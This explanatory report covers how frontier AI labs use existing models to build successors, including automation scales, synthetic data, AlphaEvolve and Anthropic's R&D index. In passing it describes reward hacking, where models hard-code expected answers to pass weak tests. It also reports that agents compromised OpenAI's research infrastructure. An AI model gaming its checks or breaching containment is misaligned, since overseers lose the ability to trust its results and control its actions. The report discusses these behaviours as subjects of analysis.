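# Recursive self-improvement in AI labs, and whether long-horizon planning is the missing step

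## What does it mean for AI models to build their successors?

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help build better AI systems, which in turn help build still better ones. It was a subject for theorists for decades, but it now partly describes ordinary work at frontier labs, the companies whose models are among the most capable yet built. Engineers at these labs use the current model to write code for training the next one. People inside and outside the labs disagree about how far the process has gone and why humans are still involved.

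On 2 April 2026, Google DeepMind researcher Mostafa Dehghani said on Matt Turck's MAD Podcast that almost every lab relies heavily on its previous models to build new ones. He said "long-horizon and full automation" were still missing. Dehghani has worked on Google's Gemini models, but he was also describing other companies' labs, and outsiders have few ways to check his account. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, complains that public evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

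Video Highlight's *AI is Already Building AI* summarizes the rest of the conversation, but it looks machine-generated (it garbles Dehghani's name), so its paraphrases are less trustworthy than the quoted words. According to the summary, Dehghani expects that once AI development is fully automated, people will no longer be the bottleneck in improving models, and the main remaining task will be supplying enough computing power. Progress could then speed up dramatically.

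Dehghani also names obstacles other than long tasks. The critical one is evaluation. Teams move fast where they have a concrete measure of success and struggle where they have none, and deciding what to measure is partly a philosophical problem. Labs also need infrastructure in which a model can safely do an engineer's work. A loop that trains only on its own output risks model collapse, in which models trained on other models' data grow narrow and lose general ability, unless a strong verifier or real outside signal corrects them. If starting afresh today, Dehghani would work on fully automating long-horizon tasks, and attributes their difficulty to reliability, since even a high success rate on each step can multiply out to a low chance of finishing.

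If full automation is the goal, it is circular to say that full automation is what is missing. The explanatory part of the quoted phrase is "long-horizon". A long-horizon task needs many dependent steps, and its length is usually measured by how long a skilled person would take to do it. The phrase does not include the word "planning". An agent can fail a long task because its plan was bad, because it made mistakes carrying out a good plan, or because the idea was never worth pursuing. Dehghani's point about compounding errors fits mistakes in execution better than bad planning. "AI cannot yet plan far enough ahead" is therefore one reading of the claim, and it needs its own evidence. "Planning" can also mean different things. *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), an interview study of AI researchers, separates planning a research direction from planning an experiment.

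### How a lab makes a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, a very large collection of adjustable numbers called weights that together turn text (and often images or sound) into a prediction. To make one, staff first gather text, code and images, remove duplicates and junk, and decide the proportions of the mix. In the next stage, called pretraining, the network works through this data and predicts each piece from the pieces before it. After every batch of predictions, the training program calculates how each weight contributed to the error and adjusts it slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After trillions of words, the model has learned a great deal but is still a poor assistant.

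Further training, which the labs call post-training, makes a model useful. The model usually learns first from examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model attempts a task many times, something scores the attempts, and the program adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. A coding task may be scored by automatic tests, and an essay by a person or another model, which is much less reliable. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl write in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that by October 2025 every major general-purpose model went through reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning, and that the gains were most striking where answers are easy to verify. According to Video Highlight, Dehghani thinks pretraining remains the foundation, while post-training currently brings large improvements at lower cost.

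Throughout development, staff run intermediate versions of the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with an agreed scoring method, to see which abilities have improved and which have got worse. Dehghani mentions that work on image abilities can make a model worse at coding or mathematics. Before release, staff also test for dangerous abilities. Releasing the model takes further engineering to serve it to users quickly and cheaply, add safeguards and keep the system running.

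Developing an AI model involves repeated trial and error. Before a lab commits a large cluster of chips to one big run, its researchers test designs, data mixes and training recipes on small models, and they discard most of what they try. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, divides this work into engineering and research. Engineering means writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing the training. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out what to try next. An AI system could do nearly all of the engineering and still not be building its successor in any strong sense, because somebody else would be deciding what the successor should be.

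### One name for three different things

Most of the AI systems that do this work are now agents. An agent is an AI model that works through many steps with tools such as a code editor, a terminal or a computing cluster. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 research papers, distinguishes a bare model that answers once from an agent, which runs the same model in a loop with tools and memory. The survey uses the term "harness" for everything around the model, including its instructions, tools, stored notes and rules for when to stop.

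Chen and colleagues also complain that the field's terms (self-refine, self-reward, self-play, self-evolve) lump together very different ambitions. The most modest is for a model to improve its own answers or tools, which does not produce a new model. It can draft, criticise and revise an answer without changing its weights, but the benefit is lost when the session ends. An agent can also rewrite parts of its own harness, and those changes last. Results are mixed even at this level. The survey describes an influential negative result in which language models largely failed to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, such as the output of running the code, and sometimes made a right answer wrong.

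The first half of Dehghani's claim describes a model helping people build the next model, which is not new. In *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, an Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times, the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun points out that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. People still set the goals and decide what to keep. This counts as recursive self-improvement on the broad definition, but it is only partly automated.

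Some people reserve the term "recursive self-improvement" for a model that builds its successor alone. Anthropic defines it as an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and says it has not reached that point. "Full automation" is a less ambiguous name for AI choosing, running, judging and applying the research that produces its successor, without needing a person at any step.

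The companies do not agree on which of these they mean. According to the Los Angeles Times piece, some count any AI feedback that goes into improving models, while others count only AI that pursues that goal fully autonomously. Two executives could therefore agree on every fact about their labs and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has arrived. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) adds another meaning, applying the term to models that keep learning after their training has finished. Dehghani calls this continual learning and treats it as separate, because its purpose is to keep a model's knowledge current, while self-improvement makes the model more capable.

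Ways of using AI to build its successors differ in who or what checks that a change was an improvement. Chen and colleagues distinguish work in which a person reviews each change, work in which an automatic signal does the checking while people audit the outcomes and control deployment, and a closed loop in which the system generates, validates and applies its own changes. Nearly all the papers they surveyed have people auditing an automatic signal. As they acknowledge, this is decent evidence about published research but weaker evidence about frontier labs, which choose what to publish. They use a stricter test for "open-ended recursive self-improvement", in which the system rewrites its own standard of "better" as well as itself. Full automation does not strictly require this. An AI could in principle build a series of successors against one fixed set of tests, though those tests might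 not remain a meaningful measure of improvement.

### Why the last step matters: Good's argument

The worry and hope about removing people from AI development altogether go back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965, Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

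Good's argument starts with a machine that already beats people at everything, whereas the labs' models beat people at some parts of AI research and still need people for others. His argument therefore doesn't settle whether a partly automated loop will lead to runaway improvement, or even speed up much. In Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho note that an intelligence explosion, on some definitions, could begin well before full automation, because AI would already be giving researchers substantial help.

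### A scale for how much of the work AI does

AI's role in building its successors can range from helping people to building alone, and a word like "heavily" doesn't show where a lab falls in that range. In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, proposed a scale for this, modeled on O\*NET, the database that economists use to break American jobs into tasks. The O\*NET entry closest to a frontier-lab researcher was too vague to help, so Denain and colleagues made their own list of more than sixty tasks in six categories and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far they think current AI automates it. The levels are also labeled AL0 to AL5, as in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a news report on Anthropic's use of the scale to measure its own research. Claude led 26% of that research in August 2026.

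One job on Epoch AI's list is watching training runs and restoring them when they go wrong. Suppose that a run keeps crashing. The six levels might then look like this:

| Level | What AI contributes | When a training run keeps crashing |
|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | Nothing | An engineer reads the logs and finds the fault unaided. |
| AL1, marginal | Occasional convenience, such as a lookup or a polished write-up, with the work itself unchanged | The engineer asks a chatbot what an error message means, then investigates as before. |
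| AL2, assists | Real speed-ups on parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything | A model writes a script that groups the crashes by type. The engineer checks it and decides where to look. |
| AL3, collaborates | Large chunks of the task under close direction, while a person makes the calls and joins the pieces | The engineer names several suspect settings. An agent tests each one and reports back, and the engineer picks the next test. |
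| AL4, leads | Most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | The engineer asks for the cause. The agent chooses the tests, isolates the fault and proposes a fix, which the engineer approves. |
| AL5, autonomous | The whole task, with little or no human involvement | The agent notices the crashes, finds the cause, applies the fix and restarts the run before anyone asks. |

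A real case Anthropic describes looks like AL4. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer asked Claude to investigate, giving it little more than some text and access to the cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that it would normally take two to three days. A person still noticed the problem and decided it was worth solving.

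Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective. The line between AL3 and AL4, for instance, depends on what a rater counts as close direction. A more basic limit is that each rating covers a single task. An agent could reach AL5 at restarting crashed runs in a lab where people chose every experiment, so full automation also requires AI to decide which tasks to do. It may not require AI to do every task on the list, since some exist only because people do the work. Epoch AI gives the example of a memo summarising the main findings, which agents might not need if they have other ways to pass results to one another.

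The scale also doesn't measure task length. A two-hour repair and a six-month research programme can both be rated AL4, although "long-horizon" refers to the difference between them. Assessing Dehghani's claim requires both measures. The first half implies that most labs have reached at least AL2 or AL3 across much of their work. The second half implies that the tasks still short of AL5 are mainly long ones, and that they would reach it if agents got better at long tasks and nothing else. But some of the tasks that are hardest to automate may not be long. Epoch AI lists deciding whether to scale up a post-training recipe among the tasks that call for taste, and a good researcher might make that decision in an afternoon.

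## How is an existing model used to make the next one?

An existing model can help make its successor by producing training material or by doing engineering work. The training material includes text, example answers, practice tasks and grades. Mistakes in it can end up in the successor's weights. Engineering mistakes more often waste time and computing power, though an unnoticed bug can also damage a model. Outsiders know about the data and grading methods mainly from academic research.

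### Filtering and writing the training data

Labs start with far more text than their staff could read. To filter it, staff can describe the pages they want, such as clear explanations with few errors, and have an existing model score a sample. Running a large model over trillions of words would cost too much, so they train a small model to imitate the scores, run it over all the text, and keep the higher-scoring pages. To check the filter, staff read samples and train two small models, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text, and compare their benchmark results. A filter that favours polished prose may still throw out forum posts and repair notes with facts that appear nowhere else, and the benchmarks may not cover those facts.

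An existing model can also write training text. It might turn a messy web page into a clean explanation, or a textbook chapter into questions with worked answers. GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini* (2026), a secondhand account in German, reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, describes this as an important part of Gemini's training. He says the model generates data and explores possible solutions to find strategies missing from human-written data, but Google still relies on human data to keep its models useful in everyday life.

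Rewriting can make text look better without making it more accurate. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which nine models revised literary translations across seven language pairs. The revisions mostly improved fluency, style and terminology. They improved faithfulness to the original less, and they moved the text towards the revising model's own habits instead of correcting the draft's errors. The study tested translations, not pretraining data, but a lab that rewrote its pretraining data this way could keep the old errors while making the prose smoother and more uniform.

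### Distillation, and how quality gets lost

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the simplest version, the teacher answers a large set of prompts and the student learns to produce the same answers. The student can also learn from the probabilities that the teacher gave to every possible next word, which contain more information than the written answer. If the teacher wrote "big", for example, the probabilities might show that "large" was nearly as likely and "purple" was very unlikely. If p(w) is the teacher's probability for a word w and q(w) is the student's, the training program adjusts the student to minimise −Σ p(w) log q(w), summed over all possible words. This sum is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match.

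Matching the teacher can produce a cheaper model, but not a better one. To surpass the teacher, the student needs better answers than the teacher usually gives. A lab can get them by having the teacher attempt a hard problem many times, keeping the attempts that pass a test, and training the student on those. The student then learns to do in one attempt what took the teacher many. Where no test exists, staff have to read samples or rely on another model's ratings. Even with a test, some bad material can get through, because faulty reasoning sometimes reaches the right answer.

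Repeated training on model output can also lose information even when each output looks fine. Suppose one document in a thousand explains a certain rare disease, and a model trained on this data writes about the disease equally often. The lab then has the model write 1,000 documents and trains the next model only on those. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is (999/1000)^1000, about 37%. If none does, the next model learns nothing about it, and neither does any later model in the chain. Common subjects are much more likely to appear in the sample, so rare facts and unusual phrasings tend to disappear first. Real training sets are far larger, but they also contain many more rare facts and phrasings that could be lost this way.

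This narrowing is part of model collapse, the danger Dehghani raised. Errors can also build up, because each model learns its predecessor's mistakes as if they were facts. Selecting only the highest-scoring outputs can speed up the loss of variety. Chen and colleagues also describe self-confirming loops, in which a model is trained on its own outputs because it rated them highly. They trace all these failures to weak checks.

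Synthetic data does not always cause collapse. In the example, keeping the original thousand documents in the mix would have kept the disease in it. Outside checks help by adding information that the model's own guess did not contain, such as a program's confirmation that a proof is valid or that some code runs. A lab is therefore much better off adding tested model output to human data than replacing human data with untested output.

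### Practice tasks and grades

Each practice task for reinforcement learning needs an isolated environment, tools and a way to score the result, and an existing agent can build all of these. It might take a working piece of open-source software, remove a feature, write instructions for restoring it and use the software's tests as the scorer. An automatic check can first confirm that the original software passes the tests and the damaged version fails them. Staff can also have several models try the task to make sure it is neither trivial nor impossible, and read a sample of the attempts.

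If the tests are too lax, a model can pass by writing the expected answers into its code instead of restoring the feature. Raising the score without doing the job is called reward hacking, and once a model stumbles on such a trick, reinforcement learning makes it more common. If the tests are too strict, they penalise good solutions that the agent building the task did not foresee.

The environment can also fail to contain the model. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company discovered in July 2026 that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down the service that runs isolated training environments, and later restored it with many more restrictions. The amount of reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted their work.

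When no automatic test exists, as with essays or advice, a lab can have a grading model score each answer to a question against a list of criteria. It can also use people's choices between pairs of answers to train a reward model, which learns to score answers so that the gap between two scores predicts how often people prefer one answer to the other. In the usual formula, equal scores predict an even split, and a two-point lead predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring answer about 88% of the time. The reward model can then grade millions of answers without a person reading them.

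Staff check a grader by comparing its scores with people's scores on a sample of answers. But the model in training soon produces answers unlike those in the sample, partly because it learns to produce whatever the grader scores highly. If the grader slightly favours long answers, the successor will probably give overlong ones. A grader from the same family as the model it grades may also miss the same errors. Chen and colleagues rank the possible checks, with formal verifiers such as proof-checking programs at the top and a model's assessment of its own work at the bottom. The strongest demonstrations of self-improvement use checks from the top of that ranking, while systems that reward themselves tend to end up exploiting flaws in their own grading.

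### Writing code, and the example of AlphaEvolve

A coding agent takes a request and a lab's existing code, and returns a proposed change. At Anthropic, where Claude now writes most new code, an automated Claude reviewer checks every change for bugs and security flaws before it is merged. Anthropic tested the reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Engineers had written the code containing those bugs, so the test doesn't show how well Claude catches its own mistakes.

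The fullest public account of AI-written code speeding up AI training concerns AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini models. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain, a person decides what counts as better and the agent looks for a way to achieve it. The person supplies a working program, which can be very crude, and marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. The person also writes an evaluation function, which runs any version of the program and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

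1. It picks an earlier program from a database and puts it into a prompt for Gemini, along with its scores and some other programs as inspiration.
2. Gemini proposes edits, each consisting of a passage to find and a passage to put in its place. In the 2025 version, a fast model produced many proposals and a stronger, slower one added occasional better ones.
3. AlphaEvolve applies the edits and runs the new program, starting with small tests and moving on to harder ones only if the program does well.
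4. It stores the program and its scores in the database, which favours good programs but also keeps some unusual ones so that the search doesn't get stuck on variations of a single idea.

Testing one candidate can take around 100 hours of computing, spread over many machines, and a search may involve thousands of proposals. The search can still work when most proposals are bad, because the evaluation function rejects the bad ones. To find out which parts of AlphaEvolve mattered, Novikov and colleagues removed them one at a time in a search for faster ways to multiply matrices (tables of numbers). Results got worse when Gemini always started from the original program. They also got worse when the team used only a small model, so a better Gemini should improve AlphaEvolve.

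Training Gemini involves multiplying very large matrices, which chips do by cutting them into tiles. The best tile size depends on the matrices' shapes, the chip's memory and much else, so engineers usually find it by slow searches or write rules by hand. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule, scoring each candidate by how fast the multiplication ran on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. The scoring used half of a collection of matrix shapes from real work, and the other half was kept for testing the final rule. Changing the tile size does not change the mathematical operation, so AlphaEvolve could not gain speed by getting the multiplication wrong.

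The new rule made this kernel (a small, heavily used program) 23% faster on average than the experts' version, and cut Gemini's overall training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel accounted for only about 5% of training time, so speeding it up further could not have saved much more than 5% in total.

Google's accounts are less consistent about the labour saved. Novikov and colleagues wrote that the work usually takes several months of engineering, while Google DeepMind (2025) said weeks in its announcement. Both say AlphaEvolve reduced this to days of automated experiments. Those days may not include all the human preparation. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, experts spent many months working out the constraints and scoring needed to steer it towards valid solutions.

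AlphaEvolve's other large saving was in Google's data centres, where a machine can run out of memory while its processors sit idle. Using a simulator built on past workloads, AlphaEvolve developed a short formula for choosing which machine should take each job. Engineers then tested the formula on recent workloads that the search had not used. After they deployed it everywhere, measurements confirmed that it recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. The formula only ranks machines that can already run the job, so a poor ranking would waste capacity but not break anything.

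In 2025, AlphaEvolve also sped up a version of FlashAttention, a widely used kernel, by 32%, but this was for running a finished model, not training one, and people had to confirm that the code was correct for all possible inputs. It also removed unnecessary bits from a TPU circuit, but other design tools independently found the same improvement later in the design process.

Google DeepMind's May 2026 update, *AlphaEvolve*, describes the system as a regular tool for designing the next TPUs. Google has built one of AlphaEvolve's circuit designs into them but gives no figure for the saving. AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for what a computer should keep in its fast memory, work that had taken people months. It reduced excess writing to storage in Google's Spanner database by 20%. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models.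 That is a far bigger gain than Google reported for Gemini, perhaps because specialists had already tuned Google's code heavily. Google DeepMind gave no new figure for Gemini's training time, and Google Cloud uses the original 1% figure to advertise AlphaEvolve to businesses.

General coding agents can run a similar loop. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up, so the starting code evidently leaves a lot of room for improvement. A lab's main training code leaves much less, so a 52-fold gain there is unlikely.

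### Running experiments and watching the training

An agent with access to a computing cluster can prepare an experiment, launch it, read the logs and report the result. According to GoogleWatchBlog's account of Kavukcuoglu's remarks, models in parts of Google's research also test hypotheses on their own by building, training and evaluating test models. Agents directly control some of the computing power set aside for Gemini, and Google plans to increase their share. People make the final decision on releases. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, described the arrangement in Big Technology's *Far from RSI?* as self-improvement loops running "along with AI researchers", and added that Google was "pretty far from the end state".

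An agent can also watch a large training run around the clock for crashes, failing chips and odd changes in the model's error rate, and propose a fix or restart the run. The fix may treat only a symptom, though. For example, skipping a batch of data that causes a crash gets the run going again but may hide a fault that affects the rest of the data. Wrongly stopping a large run is also expensive, so there is good reason to require a person's approval for the bigger interventions.

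The clearest published case of a model helping with its own training is OpenAI's GPT‑5.3‑Codex. *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (February 2026) called it "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself". The team behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, used early versions of the model to debug its training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results. During the training run, Codex tracked patterns, analysed the quality of the model's interactions and proposed fixes. It also built applications that showed researchers how the new model's behaviour differed from that of earlier ones. Engineers used it to improve the model's harness and to find out why the system was failing to reuse stored results. After launch, it adjusted the number of chips as traffic rose and fell.

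These jobs were useful, but they fall well short of a model designing itself. An early version had to exist before it could help, and researchers used what it built to understand the model for themselves. In a product announcement, OpenAI reported a "powerful acceleration" of its teams' work, but it did not measure how long the training would have taken without Codex. The case shows that an unfinished model can do real work on its own development, but it is weak evidence of how much difference that work made.

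By September, OpenAI had better evidence that agents were taking over troubleshooting. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers with failing experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. Posts in a main technical help channel also fell, and OpenAI knew of no other human-run channel where the questions had moved. Researchers seem to have changed whom they ask for help, a change in behavior that is harder to exaggerate than an estimate of one's own productivity. This change doesn't show that the resulting models were better.

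### Evaluating the result

Once a new model can answer questions, existing models can write test problems for it, play the part of a user, grade its answers and search thousands of conversations for signs of trouble. Staff get scores and a list of suspicious cases, some of which they can check by hand. They are much less likely to notice problems that the existing models didn't flag.

GPT‑5.3‑Codex helped evaluate itself. A researcher wanted to know how much more work it did per turn than its predecessor, so the model wrote simple text-matching rules to count clarifying questions, signs of progress, and positive or negative replies from users. It ran these over all the session logs and reported that users were happier and that it made more progress per turn. Text matching is a crude way to measure happiness, and the model under evaluation also chose what to count. But a person can at least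 inspect these short rules, unlike a grading model's judgement. Anthropic relies on a grading model when it reports how often Claude succeeds at employees' coding tasks, with a separate Claude deciding which sessions count as successes.

### Which uses feed back into the next round?

A use of AI feeds back if it makes the next model, or the agent built around it, better at the same kind of work. Training data can do this, since a model trained on better examples may write better examples for its successor. Repairing a crashed run saves an engineer's time but doesn't make the next model better at repairing runs. The lab can spend the saved time on research, so one-off savings still help indirectly.

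| Use of the existing model | What the next round inherits | Does it feed back? |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering and writing data, distillation | Different weights | Yes, if the checks remove more errors than the process adds |
| Building practice tasks, grading answers | Different weights | Yes, on the same condition |
| Improving an agent's harness | A better agent around the same model | Yes |
| Faster training code, better scheduling and chips | Cheaper computing | Partly: the saving lasts, but the next one is no easier to find unless the extra computing produces a better model |
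| Writing routine code, running experiments | Tools and results | Only if they improve the next model or agent |
| Watching runs, finding faults | A run that finishes sooner | Mostly a one-off saving of labour |
| Evaluating the new model | A list of weaknesses | Only if the lab uses the list to choose the next training data or tasks |

In 2025, AlphaEvolve had closed only part of the self-improvement loop. It ran on Gemini and reduced Gemini's training time, but Novikov and colleagues called the gains "moderate" and said that each round of feedback took months. If AlphaEvolve cut training time by another 1% every six months, the total saving after five years would be only about 10%. They hoped to go further by distilling the solutions that Gemini reaches with AlphaEvolve's help into the next Gemini, but had not yet done so. Kavukcuoglu now makes a much stronger claim, crediting self-improvement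 with driving the recent leap in Gemini's abilities (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*).

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a more direct loop tested at the company Weco AI. The system, AIDE², rewrites the harness of an AI research agent but leaves the model's weights unchanged. Each rewritten agent gets the same budget to work on a set of AI research tasks. It receives one set of scores as it works, but AIDE² judges it on hidden data, so gaming the visible scores is less useful. If the rewritten agent beats the best one so far, the next round starts from it.

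In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites and kept seven, which raised the agent's grade from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years scored 0.749. The final version also matched or beat the staff's agent on four outside benchmarks. On a separate set of tasks, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55% to 32% during the run, compared with 39% for the staff's agent. Two other runs also produced improvements, though they kept only two and four rewrites.

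However, the agent that Weco's staff had built did the rewriting throughout the main run, and it stayed the same while the agent it was rewriting got better. Srikanth and colleagues later gave the rewriting job to one of the improved agents, which also produced rewrites worth keeping. But the results were noisy and more runs would have cost too much, so they could not establish whether it was any better at improving agents than the staff's agent.

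## How many labs do this, and how much of the work is done by AI?

Dehghani's phrase "almost every lab" covers companies that disclose very different amounts about their work. Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how their own staff use AI. Google has described particular systems, such as AlphaEvolve, and its executives have made broader claims. The evidence about Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI is less direct.

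| Developer | What is public | Date | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged in May | June 2026 | Company measurement |
| Anthropic | Claude led 26% of AI research and development in August | September 2026 | Company measurement, with Claude as the rater |
| OpenAI | Agents ran for 3.1 workdays per workday of human labour | September 2026 | Company measurement of use |
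| Google DeepMind | AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1% | 2025 | Company measurement of one system |
| Google DeepMind | Models test hypotheses on their own in parts of its research | 2026 | Executive's remark |
| Microsoft | A vision of more automated AI development under supervision | Reported September 2026 | Statement of plans |
| xAI | A vision of the same general kind | Reported September 2026 | Statement of plans |
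| Meta | A research vice-president co-signed a call for labs to disclose how automated their research is | September 2026 | Personal statement |
| Leading Chinese developers | Not established | – | – |

The claim is well supported for Anthropic and OpenAI, and probably for Google DeepMind, where Dehghani works and can speak from experience. It is less well supported for the other labs. The Los Angeles Times article reports what xAI and Microsoft plan to do, but a company can announce plans for automated research long before its engineers work that way.

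The evidence on Meta is weaker still. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές προειδοποιούν ότι η πρόοδος στην AI μπορεί να ξεπεράσει την ανθρώπινη* (2026), a Greek news report, describes a paper in which senior staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft asked policymakers to examine how far their own companies had automated AI research. The signatories included Dawn Song, Meta's vice-president for AI research, and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. They signed in a personal capacity, and Meta and Microsoft declined to comment. People in those jobs probably wouldn't have asked for this if their companies had automated none of the research, but the request doesn't show how much they had automated.

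It is unclear whether the leading Chinese developers use their existing models to build new ones. Coding agents save labour in any country, so it would be surprising if these developers didn't use AI at all.

Dehghani said that labs build new models with their own previous ones, which is not quite the same as using AI heavily. A lab's engineers could work faster with a coding agent bought from a competitor, but a better model of their own would not speed up the next round of development unless they switched to it.

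Outside observers mostly agree with Dehghani about the leading companies. CSET reported after a July 2025 expert workshop that these companies had started using their own systems to speed up research, with each generation helping to build the next. Hyperdimensional's newsletter essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* goes further, describing America's major labs as automating "large fractions" of their research and engineering. But the essay explicitly assumes that lab staff are telling the truth about how much of their code AI writes. Their agreement adds little independent support, because these observers got much of their information from the labs.

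### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out. It calls the measure the Anthropic R&D Automation Index and describes it as a prototype. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how the company built it:

1. Anthropic sampled its internal work records from July 2026, including documents and messages on Slack, the workplace chat service. From these it compiled about 15,000 tasks involved in developing its models.
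2. It grouped the tasks into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the finest level. A broad category might be keeping training runs going, and a fine one might be restarting a run after a chip fails.
3. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed.
4. A separate Claude model, acting as judge, rated the work on Epoch AI's scale from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (fully autonomous).

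Claude led 26% of the work in August, meaning that it worked from a high-level request under supervision (AL4). More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, including that 26%, so at least 64% was at AL3, where Claude works under close direction. In the Bloomberg report *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary writes that Claude "collaborates" with staff on about 90% of their work, which does not distinguish between the two levels.

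According to Mint, none of the work that Anthropic measured reached AL5, so the 26% is a share of work that people still requested and supervised.

Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% six months later. That may be a transformation, but a scale with a few broad levels can exaggerate a steady change. Suppose that in February, Claude could do most of the steps in a hundred kinds of task but needed an engineer to choose the next step every twenty minutes. The judge would rate all of them AL3. If a somewhat better model needed an engineer only every two hours, many of them might move up to AL4. The share of work at AL4 would then jump, even though the way each task was done had not changed much.

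Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, told the Los Angeles Times that Anthropic's plots show its research "becoming closer and closer to fully autonomous". The trend in the figures supports him, but it is much harder to judge how far the research still has to go, because moving from AL4 to AL5 means working with no supervisor at all, and no category has yet reached AL5.

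Anthropic's method for building the index also leaves room for error, because Claude rated Claude and a grader can miss the errors of a model from its own family. Even a separate judge might accept a confident account of finished work without checking it. Having people rate a sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings would be a good check. Anthropic acknowledges that comparing labs would require common methods and independent verification. According to Ghaffary, the company plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to its own staff's.

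Work records also capture some kinds of work better than others. An agent logs everything it does, but a researcher who abandons an idea on the walk home or talks a colleague out of an experiment over lunch may leave no record. If the sample misses such tasks, the index overstates Claude's share of the work where research judgement matters. Some work also happens outside the company. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* gives the example of negotiating to acquire a collection of undigitised scientific papers, a task it expects AI to find difficult for some time.

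The share of the work done by AI also depends on how much each task counts. Suppose a team fixes nineteen routine faults in a week and makes one decision about which design to use for the next model. If Claude leads only the nineteen repairs, it has led 95% of the tasks. Its share might be 80% if measured by hours, and very small if measured by how much the week's work affected the next model. All three figures would be correct, but only the last would help much in judging how close Claude is to building its own successor.

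### Who writes Anthropic's code?

Anthropic's figures on code are narrower than the index, but they come from counting lines rather than from a model's judgement. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. Before Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. One employee said it had been about five months "since I last wrote any code myself".

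Anthropic's leaders have given an estimate of 90% or more, which also includes scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's contributions, and because other software automatically generated some of the lines not credited to Claude.

The typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The introduction to the same essay gives the same multiple, but for today's output compared with the average for 2021 to 2025. Output per engineer stayed flat through 2024 and began to climb in 2025, so including 2025 in the baseline should make the multiple smaller, and the two figures can't both be exact.

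Together, the figures suggest that 80% is too low. If an engineer now merges eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude wrote exactly 80% of it, the remaining 20% is still 1.6 times the engineer's entire earlier output. Engineers with a capable coding agent are unlikely to be typing more code by hand than before, so much of the remainder is probably automatically generated code or Claude's work that the tracking missed.

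Anthropic calls the eightfold increase in code "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures quantity and not quality. A model may use 200 lines where a careful engineer would have used 50. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Claude as they would have without AI, and Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower.

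Some of Claude's code is also work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold in Anthropic's API, the service through which other companies' software uses Claude. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. No company would have assigned someone to it for that long, so Claude didn't save four years of labour. The fixes were still useful, and they raised Claude's share of the code without replacing anyone's work. AI's share can therefore rise partly because the total amount of work has grown.

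Writing code is also just one part of developing a model. Epoch AI criticises forecasts of AI progress for relying on what is easy to measure instead of on how close AI is to doing AI research itself. Lines of code are easy to measure, so the same criticism applies to using them to estimate how much of a lab's work AI does.

### How much do OpenAI's researchers use agents?

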